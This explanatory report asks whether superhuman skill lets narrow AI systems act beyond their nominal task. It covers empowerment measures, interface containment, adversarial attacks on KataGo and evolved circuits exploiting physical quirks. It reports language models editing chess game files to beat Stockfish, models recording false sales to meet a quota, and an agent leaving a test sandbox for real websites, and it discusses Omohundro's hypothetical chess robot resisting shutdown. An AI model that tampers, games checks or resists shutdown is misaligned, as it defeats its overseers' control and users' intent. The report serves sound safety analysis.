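# Does superhuman skill widen what a narrow AI system can do?

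## What a narrow domain is and what its action space contains

A narrow AI system is one built for a single task, such as playing chess, setting prices or proving theorems. Several such systems now do their task better than any person, and people who study AI safety disagree about what that skill implies. Some argue that a skilful enough system will find ways of acting that its designers never considered, so nobody can tell from the name of its task how much harm it could do. Others reply that a system can act only through the outputs its designers gave it, and that restricting those outputs well limits the harm at any level of skill.

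A household device illustrates the disagreement. It reads a thermometer in a small room and switches a heat lamp on or off once a second, and its maker sells it as a heating controller. For years it has followed a simple rule, turning the lamp on when the room is below 18 degrees and off when it is above. The maker then replaces the rule with a program that searches for the best switching pattern and keeps the room steadier than any engineer could. The program controls the same switch, but the lamp stands near a window, where people in the street can see it, and shares a circuit with a freezer next door. Can the better program do more things, or only do the same thing better?

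### The vocabulary

A system's *nominal domain* is the task set by its designers or by a rule. For the controller, this is heating. A system's *interface* is the signals it may send and receive, together with the hardware and software that carry them. The controller sends "on" or "off" and receives a temperature, and its interface also includes the relay, the wiring and the lamp. The definition includes hardware because hardware has effects of its own. When the lamp receives "on", it produces light as well as heat, and it draws current.

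A *coupling* is a causal link between what a system does and something outside its nominal domain. The light through the window and the load on the freezer's circuit are both couplings. Couplings create *affordances*, which are things the surroundings allow a system to do. The word comes from the psychologist James Gibson. According to *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), he held that animals and people see places in terms of what they can perceive and do there. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, applies the word to AI systems, with internet access as the standard example. An affordance is *unmodelled* if the designers did not consider it. The controller can signal to the street with a lamp, but this affordance is unmodelled because heating engineers think of a lamp as a source of warmth.

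*Capability* here means how well a system searches for and carries out strategies that raise its score or serve its goal. Published definitions vary. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "capabilities" for the actions that a system can execute with its tools, such as running code, and "affordances" for its components and design. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". If tools counted as capability, adding a second switch to the controller would make it more capable, but under the definition used here it only widens the interface. This report separates the two so that the definition alone doesn't settle whether capability raises the stakes.

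The *consequence ceiling* is the worst outcome that a system could cause where it is deployed. It is a property of the deployment, not of the program. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, contrasts an AI system that transliterates archival documents for an army with one in active use for targeting. Both work in a military environment, but a malfunction does far more harm in targeting than in the archive.

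### Three sets of outcomes

The *considered outcomes* are those the controller's makers had in mind when they designed it, such as the temperatures the room might reach and perhaps a burnt-out lamp. The *reachable outcomes* are those that some sequence of permitted signals would bring about, whether or not anyone knows of them. Klyubin and colleagues give an example of a person having control without knowing it. A neurosurgeon may notice that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but if the person never perceives the result, they will never learn that they have this control. A system's *effective action space* contains the reachable outcomes that the system can find and bring about on purpose.

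Considered and reachable outcomes overlap, but neither set has to contain the other, since designers can also worry about things the switch could never do. The effective action space always lies inside the reachable outcomes. It may grow when the maker installs the better program, but the reachable outcomes stay the same because the switch, the window and the freezer have not changed.

People disagree about narrow systems partly because they use "action space" in two senses. An engineer who means the outcomes a controller can reach will say that its action space is the same however clever the program is. Others mean what the program can find and use, so they say a better program has a larger action space. Both are right under their own definitions. Stix and colleagues use the phrase in the engineer's sense when they write of "the entire action space made available by an affordance".

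Two disagreements remain once the terms are distinguished. The more practical one is whether anyone can know what the reachable set contains. Stix and colleagues advise decision-makors to consider every action that an affordance could enable, which amounts to asking for a full inventory. That inventory is short for a switch in a sealed box, but for a lamp by a window it includes the wiring, the street and whoever is passing. It soon becomes what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a rich domain, one that is too large to search fully and whose known rules do not let us rule outcomes out. Inventories can also miss mundane possibilities. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) ran language models in WebArena, a test environment with copies of ordinary websites. The model Qwen2.5, which was doing badly at its tasks, left the copy for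 real websites in 40% of its runs on the Reddit tasks, by a route that had been open from the start.

The other disagreement concerns signals that change the interface. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's *contextual* capabilities, what it could do now with the affordances it has, from its *reachable* capabilities, which also include what it could do with affordances it might obtain. Their example is GPT-4, a language model that might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could, given a web browser, open a calculator. In a clearer example, Song and colleagues altered a simulated shop's administration site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could work. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in during 137 of 182 runs. The same model without memory never did, and neither did the smaller GPT-4o-mini. All three agents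 faced the same website, so the administration panel was among the reachable outcomes for each, but only one had it in its effective action space. Logging in also let that agent do things it could not do before.

In a stranger case, a passer-by could read a request in the heat lamp's flashes, come in and plug the controller into the home network. The controller could then send signals that its maker never permitted. An inventory of the device as sold would miss those signals and their effects, so a sound inventory has to cover every interface to which the permitted signals can lead.

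### Counting reachable outcomes in bits

Klyubin and colleagues proposed a formal measure of how much a system can influence, which they named *empowerment*. They treat acting on the world as sending a message. The sequence of actions A is the message sent, and some later state S is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is a probability distribution over the possible action sequences. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits the later state carries about which sequence the system sent. The maximum is the largest value of I(A; S) across all ways of choosing sequences, including random methods.

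In a deterministic world, empowerment is log2 of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani derive this in *Empowerment* (2013) from the identity I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A). H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action sequence is known. If every sequence has exactly one result, H(S | A) is zero, so empowerment is the largest value that H(S) can take. H(S) is largest when all the possible results are equally likely, and it then equals log2 of their number. Sequences that lead to the same result count once. For example, an agent in a grid maze that can step in four directions or stay put has 3,125 sequences of five moves, but on open floor these end on only 61 squares, which gives 5.9 bits.

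Over ten seconds, the heat lamp's controller makes ten choices between on and off, so it can produce 2^10 = 1,024 sequences. If only the room's heat matters, there are just 11 outcomes, one for each possible number of seconds the lamp was on, from 0 to 10. If someone outside can read the flashes, each of the 1,024 sequences is a different outcome.

| What the later state records | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment |
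|---|---|---|
| Whether the lamp is on at the end | 2 | 1 bit |
| The heat given to the room | 11 | about 3.5 bits |
| The flashes, seen every other second | 32 | 5 bits |
| The flashes, seen every second | 1,024 | 10 bits |

The switch is the same in every row, and only what is coupled to it differs. A designer can therefore change the figure without changing the program or the switch. A curtain removes the street from the calculation by blocking the view from there. Fog also lowers the figure. If a watcher misreads one flash in ten, independently each time, ten flashes carry at most 5.3 bits.

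The choice of what to record is thus part of the measurement. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice as a "sensor", a matrix that selects which components of the future state count. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) divide empowerment by energy to measure efficiency, and warn that such numbers can be compared only under stated conventions about boundaries, noise and time horizon. In the original definition the sensor is the agent's own, so the controller, which has only a thermometer, scores 3.5 bits with or without a window. But Klyubin and colleagues also allow any function of what happens downstream of the actions, and anyone interested in consequences must use this option to record what happens in the street. Like the person with the neuron, the controller has influence it does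 not detect, which accounts for the missing 6.5 bits.

These capacities depend only on the channel, not on the program inside the controller, so the old thermostat rule had the same 10 bits available as the new program. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures how an agent could affect the world, not what it does, and that an agent can misjudge its own empowerment if its model of the world is poor. A system can achieve at most its capacity. For example, a controller that flipped a fair coin every second would put only about 2.7 bits into the room's heat, because totals near five come up far more often than zero or ten.

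*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves the general inequality, including for agents that adjust their later actions to what they observe. The paper states it for a human assisted by a robot, but the same reasoning applies to any agent. The maximum is taken over a set of possible behaviours that includes the agent's actual behaviour, so the agent cannot exceed it. The paper also reports a simulation of 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits over those 50,000 states, and an agent choosing the best action for its goal realised 0.497 bits on average.

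Song and colleagues' "effective empowerment" approximately measures the effective action space. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states, calculated for the way the agent actually chooses actions rather than maximized over all possible ways of choosing. It changes with the agent's skill even when the environment stays fixed. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, it fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where the agent moves disks between rods. The measure leaves out anything an agent could do but never does. It can also overstate what an agent can do. In a simulated retail service desk, small models invented a variety of invalid commands, and the varied error messages counted as influence, so the weaker models scored higher.

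Bits do not measure benefit or harm either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can arrange the surroundings of a human with four possible goals in one of two ways. In the first, the human can operate a board of seven switches, but every route to a goal is blocked. In the second, the board is frozen, but the human can reach any of the four goals. Over three steps, the first arrangement scores 9 bits and the second only about 3.7. Similarly, a thousand distinguishable flash patterns may be harmless, while a single bit can do damage if it opens the wrong valve.

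Capability adds more to the danger when the bad outcome is hard to reach by chance. Suppose one of the 1,024 patterns overloads the shared circuit and stops the freezer. A controller that switched at random would produce that pattern about once every seventeen minutes, so skill hardly matters. If the harmful pattern were two hundred seconds long, random switching would take around 10^60 seconds, and in practice only a program that searched well would produce it. Greater capability can make the worst reachable outcome something to expect, but it can't make a worse one reachable.

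### The capability argument

The *capability argument* is the claim that a capable enough optimizer, meaning a system that searches for high-scoring strategies, finds unmodelled affordances, so the task name does not limit the consequences. In its strongest form it runs:

1. A deployed system acts through hardware, software and people, and these couple its signals to things outside its nominal domain.
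2. Because of these couplings, the reachable outcomes include some that the designers did not consider, and in most real settings nobody can list them all.
3. Some of the unconsidered outcomes score higher on the system's objective than anything the designers had in mind.
4. An optimizer selects strategies by their score. The name of the task plays no part in the search unless the designers wrote it into the objective.
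5. As capability rises, the search covers more of the reachable outcomes, and the system can carry out longer and more exact strategies.
6. Therefore a capable enough optimizer will find and use unmodelled affordances, and its consequence ceiling depends on its capability and its couplings, not on its nominal domain.

Premise 3 is the most open to attack. In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky gives an extreme example. A designer asks an AI to produce smiles, expecting this to make people happy, but the option that produces the most smiles is to turn all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. Whether a narrow system has an option of this kind depends on its objective and on where its score comes from. If the heating program is scored on how steady the temperature is, it seems to gain nothing by flashing at the street, unless a neighbour who sees odd flashing tends to come round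 and close the draughty window. In that case, a program that learns by trial in the real room could discover from the thermometer alone that flashing raises its score, with no idea of what a neighbour is. A program that learned in a simulation without neighbours, and stopped learning before its maker installed it, would have had no chance to discover this.

The argument does not strictly need superhuman skill. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict precisely what it can and cannot do. This is usually because the agent is smarter than we are. But the version of the essay on Arbital, the website for which Yudkowsky wrote it, allows that a system less competent than a human overall may also be uncontainable because it searches a part of the space that humans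 handle badly. The neighbour and the window would be an example. For such a system, the argument depends less on premise 5 and more on premises 1 to 3.

### The interface argument

The *interface argument* is the claim that a restricted interface bounds what a system can do at any level of capability. Its strongest form does not rely on the task name at all:

1. Everything that a system does to the world passes through its interface, provided that the interface includes the heat, light, timing and power draw of the hardware as well as the intended signals.
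2. The interface and the surroundings together fix the reachable outcomes.
3. The effective action space lies inside the reachable outcomes, whatever the system's capability.
4. For some systems, designers can restrict the signals and cut the couplings until they can show that even the worst reachable outcome is tolerable.
5. In those systems, no sequence of permitted signals alters the interface or leads a person to widen it.
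6. Therefore those systems have a consequence ceiling that holds at every level of capability, and nobody needs to know how capable they are in order to rely on it.

The first three premises follow almost entirely from the definitions, and a defender of the capability argument can grant them. They also explain an example from Yudkowsky, who remarks that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, yet knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The novice can know this without estimating the program's skill, because the program has no arm.

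Premises 4 and 5 are claims about particular systems, so someone has to establish them for each one. Counting bits helps with premise 4, since a system that sends k bits has at most 2^k messages to choose from, and control theory has a related bound on how far those bits can steer anything. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* mentions a research approach of this kind for an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The approach is to constrain its options so drastically that the domain becomes narrow even for the Oracle, and to do so in a way that lets us know the domain is narrow. Knowing this matters because an interface that is safe, but that nobody can show to be safe, gives its operators no assurance.

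Stix and colleagues propose a practical version of the same approach, which is to give a system only the affordances its task requires and then restrict its permissions, meaning what it is authorised to do with them. A system with access to a social media site might be permitted to read posts but not to publish any. They recommend this partly because it avoids having to settle which capabilities are dangerous and at what level. Yet they expect it to weaken with time. Operators will want to grant more access as systems become more useful, and a much more advanced system might persuade people to grant it, or get round the restrictions in ways nobody now foresees. This casts doubt on premise 5, though how much depends on who or what receives the system's signals. The heating controller cannot persuade anyone when the curtain is drawn and the lamp is on its own circuit, because no person receives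 its signals.

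## Chess and Go programs stronger than any human

The longest-running evidence for the interface argument comes from board games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, widely considered the strongest Go player in the world, by four games to one (Vazquez Nuñez, *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later program, ELF OpenGo, won all twenty of its games against four leading professionals, and that another, KataGo, went on to beat ELF OpenGo. Nobody has reported a chess or Go program of this kind winning by any means other than its moves.

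If skill alone widened what a system can do, we would expect to see it in board games, because few systems have been so far ahead of people for so long. We don't see it there, and the interface argument offers a simple explanation. On each turn a Go program picks one of at most 361 points or passes, which is less than nine bits, and the surrounding software ignores anything else. But the record also fits other explanations. Perhaps these programs had other ways to win and never searched for them, or perhaps those other ways would not have raised their scores. Each explanation predicts different results when someone changes the program or its surroundings.

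### Chess as rules and chess in the world

Yudkowsky distinguishes chess as a set of rules from a game of chess that somebody actually plays. Arbital lists ways to win an actual game. A player could choose moves likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy the opponent, or try to make them forget something. They could also bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, switch pieces while the opponent looks away, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so the opponent appears to have cheated. The most exotic method is to make badly designed circuits act as a radio, use it to get onto a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent on the internet.

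A rich domain has two marks: it is too large to search fully, and we can rule out few outcomes in advance. Chess as a set of rules has only the first. We can prove that a bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, and no legal sequence of moves bribes a referee. Tic-tac-toe as a set of rules has neither mark. Yet Yudkowsky ranks tic-tac-toe played in the real world as richer than Go played purely by its rules. What the board is connected to matters more than the size of the game. As Yudkowsky points out, a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless it can also act outside the game, for example by turning some transistors into a radio and paying a bystander to punch the opponent.

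The list of ways to win combines players with very different interfaces. A program that controls only its moves, and perhaps their timing, can't switch pieces or pay bribes. It could still try to fool or annoy its opponent. The radio would require it to control the electrical activity of its own hardware precisely and usefully, and not every physical connection allows that kind of control. Arbital gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth. The pebble's gravity pulls on the Moon, but an AI presumably couldn't isolate any effect of that pull that it could control.

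The list is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's remark about the novice and the chess program. In his terms, the program is cognitively uncontainable on the chessboard but easily containable in the wider world. The novice's confidence would be misplaced if the program also had a robot arm and a goal that required using it.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess machine could be dangerous in this way. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. He asked what a robot would do if its goal were to win chess games.

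A chess-playing robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it would try to prevent that. It would also try to get more computing power and copy itself onto other machines, because both would help it play better. It would protect its goal from changes, since a future self with a different goal would play less chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks. The robot would harm people without being programmed to be hostile, because its goal counts only chess wins.

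The argument works only if the robot represents more than chess. It must be able to predict that someone will unplug it, that being unplugged would reduce its future wins, and that some action would prevent this. Omohundro assumes the system has at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions. The robot's goal must also be about the world. Omohundro observes that a robot whose goal is to maximise an internal counter of games won could increase the counter without playing chess. An ordinary chess program meets neither requirement. It searches through board positions, none of which represents being unplugged.

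*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, turns this into a general objection. According to the post, a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that its designers defined, so it is "impossible by definition" for more computing power to lead the program to pursue its goal outside that space. The post accepts that a program with a wider search space could act differently. It says that if we taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

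After that concession, the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Both can accept that a program that searches only chess positions will only play chess, and that a system that models the world and can act in it might do much more. They differ on which kind AI systems will tend to become. Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference where he spoke, to become the second kind through learning and self-improvement. Chess programs have become much stronger since 2008 without showing any sign of this. Their progress shows that a system can become extremely good at a task without moving in that direction, though it doesn't refute his claim about general, self-improving systems.

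However, "impossible by definition" is too strong, as an incident from 1997 shows. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, describes a contest in an AI class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin. The students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and gave a move as output, in a format that allowed it to name squares an enormous distance away.

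Evolved programs won many games by moving to a distant square right away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

This network could only output moves. Its designers defined its search space, and its inputs contained no information about computer memory. But the evolutionary algorithm selected networks by whether they won, and a crash counted as a win. An optimizer can therefore exploit something it does not represent, as long as the effects influence its score.

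### Why AlphaGo never spells out a threat

Go programs have a similar unused opportunity. Stones on a Go board can form letters, so a program could in principle spell out a death threat and frighten its opponent into resigning. This might work very well against some people. Why has AlphaGo never done it?

AlphaGo's interface doesn't prevent it from writing messages with its stones, because it is allowed to place them. A hundred moves can carry up to about 800 bits, enough for a hundred characters of ordinary computer text. But AlphaGo would keep playing Go even with unlimited computing power, or if it had trained on a much larger board with room for clearer letters.

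AlphaGo's model of the game contains no human psychology. The program chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, using neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate the chance of winning from each position. It was trained by imitating strong human players and by playing against copies of itself, which don't get frightened. Neither source contained games in which someone resigned because the stones spelled a threat. Its search would therefore rate moves that spell a threat as bad, and a deeper search would reject them more reliably.

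This is a problem for the fifth premise of the capability argument, that a more capable system searches more of the reachable outcomes. AlphaGo can reach an outcome in which its opponent is frightened, but getting better at Go makes it no more likely to reach that outcome, and if anything less likely.

A defender of the capability argument can reply that this depends on how DeepMind trained the program. If the same kind of program practised against very accurate simulations of human players, it might learn to intimidate them as it learns any other winning pattern, especially if the simulated players never learned to ignore the threats. It would need no new output signals, and its designers could still truthfully call it a Go program.

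The reply is plausible, but spelling a threat takes dozens of moves and half a threat probably wins nothing, so a program that learned by trial and error might never stumble on a complete one. Already knowing a language would also help the program. Researchers could test how serious these obstacles are by adding an artificial trick to the game, such as an automatic win for any player whose stones form a certain word, and checking which training methods produce programs that find it.

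What a system can bring about therefore depends on what it models and what it is trained on, as well as on its capability and interface. AlphaGo modelled Go in great depth, but nothing in its model or training connected patterns of stones to human fear. The tic-tac-toe network modelled much less, but it learned from contests in which an opponent's crash counted as a win. A system can find an unmodelled affordance either because its training rewards the results or because its own model is good enough to predict them.

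### Winning moves that KataGo missed

Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much this third factor matters even within the rules of the game. They trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. These attackers could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but they were trained differently. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas an attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it also used KataGo's neural network instead of its own to predict its opponent's replies.

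Such an attacker has an easier problem than KataGo had. A player trying to beat every possible opponent needs an answer to every reply, but an attacker facing one predictable opponent only needs a line of play that works against that opponent, which it can check by playing the moves out. Go on boards of arbitrary size is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. If games do not run too long, the version with a known opponent is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

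The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all of the next thousand games.

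They repeated the training against this defended version and found a different attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of its games against KataGo without the passing defence when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of fifty games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

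The attackers beat KataGo even though they are not good at Go and lose to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so a single scale of playing strength cannot describe what each of these players can do. Yudkowsky raised this possibility when he allowed that an agent less competent than a human might still surprise us by searching a different part of the space.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. That was enough to stop the original attacker. After further training, a modified attacker won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo, which searched about 4,000 positions per move.

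Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own training on such positions, which had continued for longer by then. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to check whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. Each defence failed against a newly trained attacker.

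| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the new training | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

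The defences did make attacks harder. For example, another attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but in only 4% at 4,096. Yet training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it attacked. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring at all, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. They suspect self-play is the underlying cause. A program that only faces an equal opponent with the same habits may never explore the positions that would reveal its mistake.

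Both sides of the dispute can use these results. They support the capability argument's claim that people cannot list what is reachable, even in a game with a few simple rules. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. The results also show that a system can have superhuman skill without having searched everything that matters, which weakens the hope of using a strong program to find every weakness in advance.

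However, every one of these attacks ended in the loss of a game of Go. Even without knowing about the ring attack, people could know that losing to it would do no further damage. A designer who has limited what the outcomes can affect does not need to anticipate such discoveries, unlike one who depends on a complete list of outcomes.

People could also understand the attacks once they saw them. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring attack without help from a computer. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games, and won even after giving it a head start of nine stones. The ring attack therefore doesn't fit what Yudkowsky calls *strong* cognitive uncontainability, a term he reserves for agents whose strategies depend on facts we don't know, so that we would not recognise a strategy as successful even if we saw it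 in advance. His example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to people in the eleventh century.

### Language models told to win at chess

In February 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, published an experiment in which language models playing chess did more than move pieces. TIME reported that the researchers told seven models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human or any of the models. Each model could reason in a text box before its next move. The researchers ran hundreds of games with each model between 10 January and 13 February.

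Some of the models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay Stockfish. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted this in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 attempted it in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) did not attempt it unprompted. Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* reports that after hints from the researchers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating in more than two-thirds of their games.

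These rates are approximate. Developers change their models without telling users, and o1-preview tampered more often in preliminary tests than in the final ones, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its restrictions between the two. R1 became so popular during the study that its service was unstable, so the researchers could not give it as much reasoning time as o1-preview.

The crucial difference from AlphaGo and KataGo is how the models entered their moves. Fortune (2025) reports that Palisade gave the models access to a shell, a text interface through which a user can run programs and read or change files, so a chess move was one of many things a model could send. Stockfish was by far the stronger player in the same games, but it only produced moves. The players that tampered were weaker at chess but had the wider interface.

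People disagree about whether the models' behaviour counts as cheating. The researchers gave the models access to the files, encouraged them to look around, and asked them to win, without mentioning a tournament or a fair test of strength. A programmer might edit a saved chess game for ordinary reasons. Palisade's staff reply that chess has well-known rules, which the models know, and that most of the models given the same instructions did not tamper. This disagreement affects how we should judge the models, but not what the experiment shows about their action spaces. At least one model could find a way to tamper and carry it out, whether or not tampering was allowed.

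A more serious weakness of the comparison with AlphaGo is that language models differ from it in two ways. They have a wider interface, and they have also learned from text about files, software and chess programs, so they can model the means of tampering as well as the game. With access to a shell, AlphaGo would probably still have only chosen points on a board, because its training gave it no use for anything else. The results for Palisade's seven models also suggest that access alone doesn't explain tampering, since all of them had the same access but their unprompted rates ranged from zero to 37%. General capability doesn't explain the pattern either, since o1 is more powerful than o1-preview and did not tamper at all.

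A wide interface therefore allows tampering but does not cause it, and a narrow interface can prevent it. If o1-preview could have sent only one chess move at a time, to a separate machine that reliably rejected everything else, it could not have altered the game files, no matter what it had learned or how much it reasoned.

Later work suggests that such behaviour also occurs outside chess, and that narrowing the interface does not remove every form of it. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users do not want. Every leading model they tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one setting, the model works in sales and uses a tool to record confirmed sales. It is the last day of the quarter, and there are too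 few genuine sales to meet its quota. Models often met the quota by recording invalid sales, and they did not need to break into anything to do this because the tool accepted false entries.

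## Circuits designed by evolutionary search

AlphaGo's chips only had to carry out the calculations for its training, so their physical quirks could not help it win a game. In two experiments by researchers from the University of Sussex, such quirks could affect the results. In each, a simple computer program searched for an electronic circuit by setting up every candidate in real components and scoring its measured behavior. One search found a circuit that relied on parts with no wire to its output. The other, a search for an oscillator, found circuits that picked up radio signals.

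Both used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts from random designs, then repeatedly scores the designs, produces more offspring from those that score well, and makes small random changes to the offspring. The algorithm contains no theory of electronics. It receives only one score for each circuit, and any change that raises the score tends to spread, whether it works through a wire, heat or a radio wave. An engineer's design rules don't affect the search unless someone writes them into it.

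### Thompson's tone discriminator

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first evolutionary search for circuits to work directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip made of many small cells that a computer can rewire by writing bits to the chip's memory. The circuit had to distinguish 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

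The task would have been trivial with a clock or a few external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. The search could use only a ten-by-ten corner of the chip, 100 of its 4,096 cells. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while each cycle of the waves lasts about a hundred thousand times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

Specifying the wiring of that corner takes 1,800 bits, so there are about 10^542 possible settings. The search tried at most 250,000 of them, in 5,000 generations of fifty circuits each. To score a circuit, the equipment played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order and measured its average output voltage during each burst. The score was essentially the gap between the average voltages for the two tones. The next generation consisted of the best circuit, unchanged, and 49 offspring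 with an average of 2.7 random changes each.

None of the first fifty circuits could do the task, and the best of them put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson writes that the waveforms along the way would have looked "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100. The whole run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

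The waveforms looked absurd because the cells were not behaving as logic gates. Designers treat a gate's output as either 0 or 1, but a gate is a small group of transistors whose output voltage can take any value in between. Digital design rules keep those intermediate values from mattering. Thompson left these rules out because he wanted the search to use whatever the silicon naturally does.

He then worked out which cells mattered by holding their outputs at constant values and checking whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells proved necessary. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields, influences that a wiring diagram would not show.

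Popular accounts exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab. In Thompson's measurements, it worked perfectly across the ten-degree range the chip had experienced during the search, roughly 26 to 36 degrees Celsius. When he warmed the chip to 43 degrees or cooled it to 23.5, the output flickered for a small fraction of the time.

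Thompson also loaded the design into a different part of the same chip. Its score fell by about 7%, which showed that it depended on the patch of silicon where it had evolved. But another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and the search restored perfect performance after only 100 more generations.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell built a board on which a computer can connect transistors and other components through a grid of programmable switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how he used it to search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The search had ten transistors and none of the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing.

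A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the search had almost nothing to build on, so he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. The score became:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The equipment took twenty readings over two milliseconds, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among them. The second term is therefore largest when the frequency is steady and on target. At 60 Hz or below, Layzell counted only the strength, because otherwise the 50 Hz hum of the British mains could have been mistaken for oscillation.

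Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

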